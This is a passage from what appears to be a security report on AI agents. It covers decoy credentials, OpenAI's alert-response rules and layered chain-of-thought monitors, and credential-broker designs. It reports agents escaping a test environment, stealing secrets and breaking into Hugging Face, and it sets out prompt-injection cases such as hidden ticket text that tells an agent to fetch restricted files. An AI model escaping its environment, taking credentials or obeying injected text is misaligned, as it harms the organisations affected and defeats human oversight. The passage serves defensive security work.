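OpenAI's plans after the incident include tripwires based on deception. A common form is a decoy credential, a key that looks valuable but gives no useful access. Defenders leave it where an attacker would look, such as in an environment variable or a secret store. No program has a reason to use the key, so any use is a strong sign of trouble. Because the alert doesn't depend on a baseline of normal behaviour, decoys are particularly suitable for agents, whose normal behaviour is hard to describe.

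A decoy among the 956 secrets might have alerted OpenAI that someone was testing them. Attackers often quickly test what they steal. In the December 2026 case, the attacker on AWS's decoy server tried the server's fake credentials within ten seconds.

A thief who copies a decoy key without using it sets off no alert, unless reading the key also triggers one. Backup software that reads every secret would then need an exception. An uncompromised agent may also pick up the key while looking for a way around an obstacle. That would be a false alarm about theft, but the owner would still want to know. Like any other alert, a decoy doesn't make anyone respond faster.

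### The new rules for responders

OpenAI has since set rules for responding to alerts from monitors that read its models' actions and chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out its next step. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

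In June the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed a good reason to let it continue, and knowing that the activity came from a test would not have counted as one.

If OpenAI had applied the same limits to the API alert of 19 July, staff would have known by 12:33 and stopped the tests by 13:03, 100 minutes before the entry for the stolen secrets. Those limits would still be too slow to stop the eight-minute takeover of November 2025 or the 86-second theft on AKS.

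OpenAI described the expanded system in October 2026. The system first runs checks on a model's internal activity that need little compute. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible, so they raise many false alarms. A language model reviews the flagged activity and a random 5% of the rest, and an investigating agent examines the cases that remain. For sensitive work, OpenAI says, the system also compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. This is a practical way to handle false alarms, because each stage can examine fewer cases more closely.

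When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The replay is an easy test, since OpenAI had already used the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise such behaviour. Better evidence comes from a real case in September, when a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

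The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing OpenAI's models, used more ordinary tools. On 28 July it noticed unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, it stopped the tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

Chain-of-thought monitoring works only on a company's own agents, since a victim cannot read an outside attacker's reasoning, while alerts on API calls work against both rogue agents and outside attackers. OpenAI says it is also setting up common monitoring of identity, network and control-plane activity across its research systems, but it has published time limits only for alerts from its model monitors.

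### Detection or prevention

Detection is worth investing in because preventive controls fail in ways nobody expects. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, but the agents still got out through flaws in Artifactory that Artifactory's own developer didn't know about. Nobody could have written a list of permissions that accounted for those flaws in advance, but an alert on unusual calls can work regardless of which flaw the intruder used.

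The argument for prevention is that people may respond too late. Ordinary monitoring brought in OpenAI's staff only after the secrets had been taken, and attackers are getting faster. An expert quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* called the move from one pod to administrator access in under 13 hours a "massive shift in offensive capabilities", though the expert dismissed talk of rogue AI as overblown. But a prepared team could have intervened during those hours, so the Hugging Face intrusion supports responding to alerts as much as it supports prevention.

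OpenAI concludes that companies need several overlapping controls that fail independently, and that they should use their own AI agents to keep testing them. Its own monitoring was not independent on 19 July, because the secret store that the agents emptied also held credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Keeping those credentials in a separate store, under a role that no research worker can use, would make it harder for one theft to expose both the secrets and the monitoring system.

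Some API calls are easier to block than to monitor. A research worker has no obvious reason to open a path from the internet, and after the incident OpenAI put controls in place to prevent the creation of internet-facing load balancers. But workers do need to read some secrets. A narrow role can limit them to a handful of secrets instead of 956, and alerts have to cover those.

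## Credential brokers and other designs that keep the credential from the agent

A credential broker is a separate service that holds credentials and makes approved calls for an agent. The agent needs only the results of those calls, such as database records, so it never has to hold the credential. The agent no longer has ambient authority over the company's cloud, and an intruder who takes over its environment finds no cloud credential to copy.

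### One request allowed and one refused

Suppose the support agent from the earlier example is working on ticket 4821, to which the customer has attached a screenshot. With a broker between the agent and the storage service, the agent gets the picture like this:

1. The agent asks the broker to read `screenshots/4821/error.png`. It proves its own identity to the broker but has no credential for storage.
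2. The broker looks up which ticket the agent is handling. It asks the system that started the session, because a hijacked agent could lie.
3. The broker compares the request with its policy, which lets support agents read the screenshots of their current ticket.
4. The broker calls the storage service with its own credential.
5. The broker returns the picture without the credential, and logs the request and the decision.

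Suppose the ticket contains hidden text telling the agent to fetch `contracts/supplier.pdf`, and the agent sends the request. The broker finds no rule that allows it, so it never calls the storage service. The agent cannot call the service directly because it has no credential to sign a request with. The refusal also leaves a log entry that an ordinary ticket would rarely produce.

The broker can be stricter than a fixed role. A role limited to the screenshots bucket would still let the agent open every customer's screenshots, but the broker can limit the agent to those for the open ticket.

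### How agents hold credentials today

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers these tools, such as a search of a company's code. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, collected 5,205 repositories of MCP servers from GitHub and had a language model read the instructions in each. The model classed 88% as needing a credential. About 53% used static (usually long-lived) keys or tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

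These are estimates from written instructions, since Skverer did not examine the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, and Skverer warns that the model probably misjudged some of the yes-or-no answers behind the 88%. The model also could not identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. Of the rest, about 86% used static keys or tokens. Skverer's employer, Astrix, sells credential management for agents and released a free tool with the survey. The tool fetches the key from a vault (a protected store for secrets) when the server starts and puts it in an environment variable. This keeps the key out of configuration files, but malicious code in the server's environment can still read it.

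In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live servers offered their tools without requiring a login, 29% required a static key or token, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records. An MCP server that holds a credential and makes calls for anyone who asks is in effect a credential broker with no access policy.

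Requiring OAuth did not make the servers safe either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one. They started with 2,428 but had to exclude many, including 316 behind strict company access controls, so the 119 may be weaker than average.

### Where the credential goes instead

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes three ways a broker can handle a call. The broker it recommends still gives the agent a credential, but a short-lived one.

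| | Proxy | Short-lived token | Lent key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | No credential for the service | A narrow token that lasts seconds or minutes | The real long-lived key, until the broker has it revoked |
| Added delay | An extra network trip on every call | One request for the token | None |
| What a thief in the agent's environment can copy | Nothing that works at the service | A token that soon expires | A key that keeps working if revocation fails |
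| Hartman's advice | Use where isolation matters most, or where a service has no short-lived tokens | Use as the main method | Use only for old services with no alternative |

Hartman prefers tokens because the agent then calls the service directly, and the broker does not become a bottleneck. With a broker, Hartman's monitoring agent would no longer hold all four of its credentials at once. To read performance figures, it would get a token valid for 60 seconds, and an attacker who took over the agent at that moment could not use the other three services.

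The 60-second token lifetime is optimistic because AWS issues role credentials for at least 15 minutes. The broker would also have to attach a session policy that denies calls after the first minute. Without that policy, the token would outlast the eight minutes the November 2025 intruder needed to gain administrator access, although a token that can only read performance figures would not have allowed that.

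The agent must give a reason for each request, but the broker only stores it for later investigation and ignores it when making the decision, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive one. Hartman submitted the design in March 2026 as an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and reports no tests of it. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026), a separate proposal from July, also keeps OAuth tokens from agents.

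Some test evidence supports the approach in the proxy column. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault made by their own company, Corvic. Code in the agent's sandbox names a connection, such as GitHub, and software outside the sandbox adds the key to the request. In September 2026 the vault passed all 16 checks they ran from inside the sandbox. A call to GitHub succeeded although the code had no key. The researchers found no key in the environment variables or in 12 places where programs usually store credentials. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and none returned a key. Neither the AWS nor the Google metadata service responded.

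One connection failed because Corvic's vault put the key for an economic data service in a header, but the service expects it in the web address. The failed call did not reveal the key. In the checks, the vault hid its keys from ordinary code in the sandbox. Kenney and colleagues did not try to hijack an agent, and they did not test what happens if an approved service redirects a request elsewhere or is compromised.

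A company can get a similar separation inside a Kubernetes pod. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that runs the agent in one container and each of its MCP servers in another. The containers have separate files and processes and share only a local network connection. Agyn puts each secret only in the container that needs it, usually the MCP server's. Code that takes over the agent's container can therefore send requests to the server but cannot read its key. A malicious MCP server cannot read the other servers' keys either.

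A compromised model might still leak credentials, contrary to Benkovich and Valkov's conclusion, because a tool might include its key in an error message. The agent's container may also still have the pod's service account token and access to the metadata service. Benkovich and Valkov do not discuss either route, so an operator would have to check that both are closed. Their evaluation compares the features of five platforms, and Agyn is the only one they credit with all seven. They report no attacks on it and no performance figures.

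Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes replacing copyable secrets altogether. Ganesan cites a survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them still valid. The proposal adapts passkeys, which let people log in to a website with a private key that stays on their device. Each agent would have a separate private key for each service, in hardware that signs with the key but never releases it. A separate program, the authenticator, would control the hardware. It would work like this:

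1. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the services and actions allowed to the agent and an expiry date.
2. When the agent wants to act, the software that runs it tells the authenticator which service is at the other end of the connection. The model cannot supply this address, so an injected instruction cannot obtain a signature for the wrong site.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate. For risky actions, it also sends a description to the person's phone and waits for approval of that one action.
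4. The authenticator signs, and the service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents or groups of incidents and contained the other two, though nobody has built the full system. One of the three is the Shai-Hulud worm, because publishing a package would need a person's approval and a key would not work from another machine. The design is weakest against malicious code on the same computer. Hardware stops that code from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature, so the code might get the authenticator to sign for it. The authenticator would try to sign only for programs it started, but an intruder with administrator rights could defeat this check.

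### When the task changes what the agent may do

A broker's policy covers the actions an agent may request, but some actions, such as creating a machine with a role attached, give the agent new permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The payment is correct and the provider delivers, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential. Every check on the purchase passes, even though the agent now has more access than it was allowed.

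In Zhu and Wang's design, the broker first quarantines whatever the provider returns so that the agent cannot use it. The broker queries the provider for what the new resource can do, then compares that with the limits of the task and with everything the agent already holds. The agent gets a handle only after this check. The handle is a reference that works only through the broker, which checks again at each use. AWS's iam:PassRole requirement addresses part of the same problem. Zhu and Wang's check also covers free resources, such as four accounts opened under different names by an agent that is allowed only one. If the agent gets a refund for a credential it bought, the broker keeps counting the credential until it has proof that nobody can use it.

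Zhu and Wang tested 60 invented cases covering machines, credentials, accounts and other resources. The software accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, they passed calls from the client software of two coding agents to Docker, which runs containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. The results are good, but Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the rules, and used no live model or cloud provider.

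The design also requires every credential to pass through the broker. At Hugging Face, a quarantine might have revealed the storage driver's permission to create pods before the agent could use the driver's token, but the agent had requested the token directly from the cluster.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, want an agent's permissions to widen when a task needs more and shrink again afterwards. The agent starts with a small set and can borrow others, within limits its owner has set, for a limited time. Each loan uses up a budget that slowly refills:

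cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w)

Here w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h is at least 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. In their example, no session may combine text from strangers, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of the three present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

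Suppose an agent has read public comments and must repair a program in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Adding write permission gives the agent a way to publish, so s becomes 3 and the rate rises to 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes, then borrows write access for another six, uses 93 units, including a small extra amount for the second request. If it had borrowed both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have used 240. The agent sees these rates while it plans, so it can choose the option that uses fewer units.

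Parkinson and colleagues also simulated a prompt injection telling an agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gained read access to eight private repositories before its budget of 600 units ran out. The system blocked it from publishing anything, even after the loans had ended, because the session had already handled sensitive data. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that real models respond to the prices. The budget is also a weak defence against theft, because a thief can copy a repository in seconds and the agent had access to each for at least 11 minutes. They accept this and recommend banning actions whose harm cannot be undone, or requiring approval each time. In their example, the ban on publishing after handling sensitive data prevented the leak, but it depends on someone correctly labelling every tool that can send data out.

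### Harmful requests that the policy allows

A hijacked agent can still ask for things its policy permits. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, on a scale where 25 is the highest priority. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for hidden instructions fell only from 25 to 12, and the score for a connection with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15. The scores are their own judgements, but the ordering is plausible because hiding a key does not change what the key allows.

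The remaining harm depends on how closely the broker's policy follows the task. The support agent must reply to customers, so hidden text in a ticket could make it send a false reply. If the broker allows replies only to the customer whose ticket is open, the false reply goes to whoever opened the ticket, probably the attacker. If the agent also has to write to other customers, such as about a fault that affects them all, the attacker can reach those customers too.

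Hartman and Ganesan add human approval for serious actions. Parkinson and colleagues cite a company whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure does not show how often people approve an attack, but it suggests that many users expect to say yes. Hartman would limit how many requests an agent can make, impose pauses after a run of approvals, and sometimes present a harmless request as suspicious to check whether the approver is paying attention. Parkinson and colleagues would combine requests. In their simulation, the owner gets one question about 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate questions, which is easier to judge, especially when the task was only to summarise some comments. Ganesan says that user studies are still needed on whether people read such requests carefully.

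### The broker as a target

A broker puts many agents' credentials in one place. LiteLLM was working much like a proxy broker when attackers stole the keys it held. Hartman presents the theft as a reason to use brokers, but it also shows the risk of keeping many credentials in one.

A compromise of the broker is the only threat on the list that Hartman rates as critical. The main mitigation is to split the broker into two programs. The first decides whether to allow a request and never handles credentials, while the second can open the vault but acts only on decisions signed by the first. An attacker who compromises the first program gets no credentials directly, but one who also controls an agent could approve that agent's requests and have the tokens delivered. An attacker who compromises the second program could intercept credentials as the program uses them, and Hartman concedes that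 no design that creates tokens this way can remove that risk.

The argument for accepting the risk is that a broker is easier to protect than an agent. It does not have to act on text from strangers or run their code, and its operator can deny it a command line and restrict its network access. These advantages do not help against a malicious software package, which is how the attackers got into LiteLLM. Ganesan's design avoids a central store of copyable secrets for services that accept its signatures, but it falls back on a broker for the rest.

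An attacker may also try to go around the broker. Hartman recommends blocking the agent's direct network path to the services behind it and checking those services' logs for calls missing from the broker's records. The metadata service should also be blocked, since an agent that can collect a node's role credentials there can use them without the broker's permission.

### Delay and blocked work

Someone has to write the broker's policy and keep it current. Hartman lets the administrator decide how detailed it should be, from access to a whole chat service down to posting in one channel. If a company grants access to the whole service, the key moves to the broker but the agent still has broad permission. To maintain the policy, Parkinson and colleagues suggest a system that proposes adding permissions to an agent's basic set when the agent borrows them for most of its tasks, and removing those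 it does not use. The owner decides, because frequent use does not prove that a permission is safe to hold all the time.

The software probably adds little delay. If a proxy adds 50 milliseconds to each call and an agent makes 200 calls in a task, the total is ten seconds. Zhu and Wang measured a median of about two milliseconds for a complete run of their checks, but only in memory, without the network, the disk or the provider's reply. One approval that takes a person five minutes adds 30 times as much delay as the proxy in this example. By default, Hartman's broker refuses a request that nobody answers within five minutes, so an agent working overnight might fail a task because nobody is there to approve it. None of these designs comes with a measurement of how many legitimate tasks it blocks in daily use.

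A broker outage can also stop all the agents at once. Hartman requires the broker to refuse new credentials if the policy program, the vault or the log is unavailable, because an intruder could otherwise disable one of them to escape control. Staff under pressure may then create an unofficial way around the broker, which Hartman lists as a separate threat. Hartman proposes an official emergency procedure that needs two people, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a review. The procedure skips the policy check but still writes to the log.
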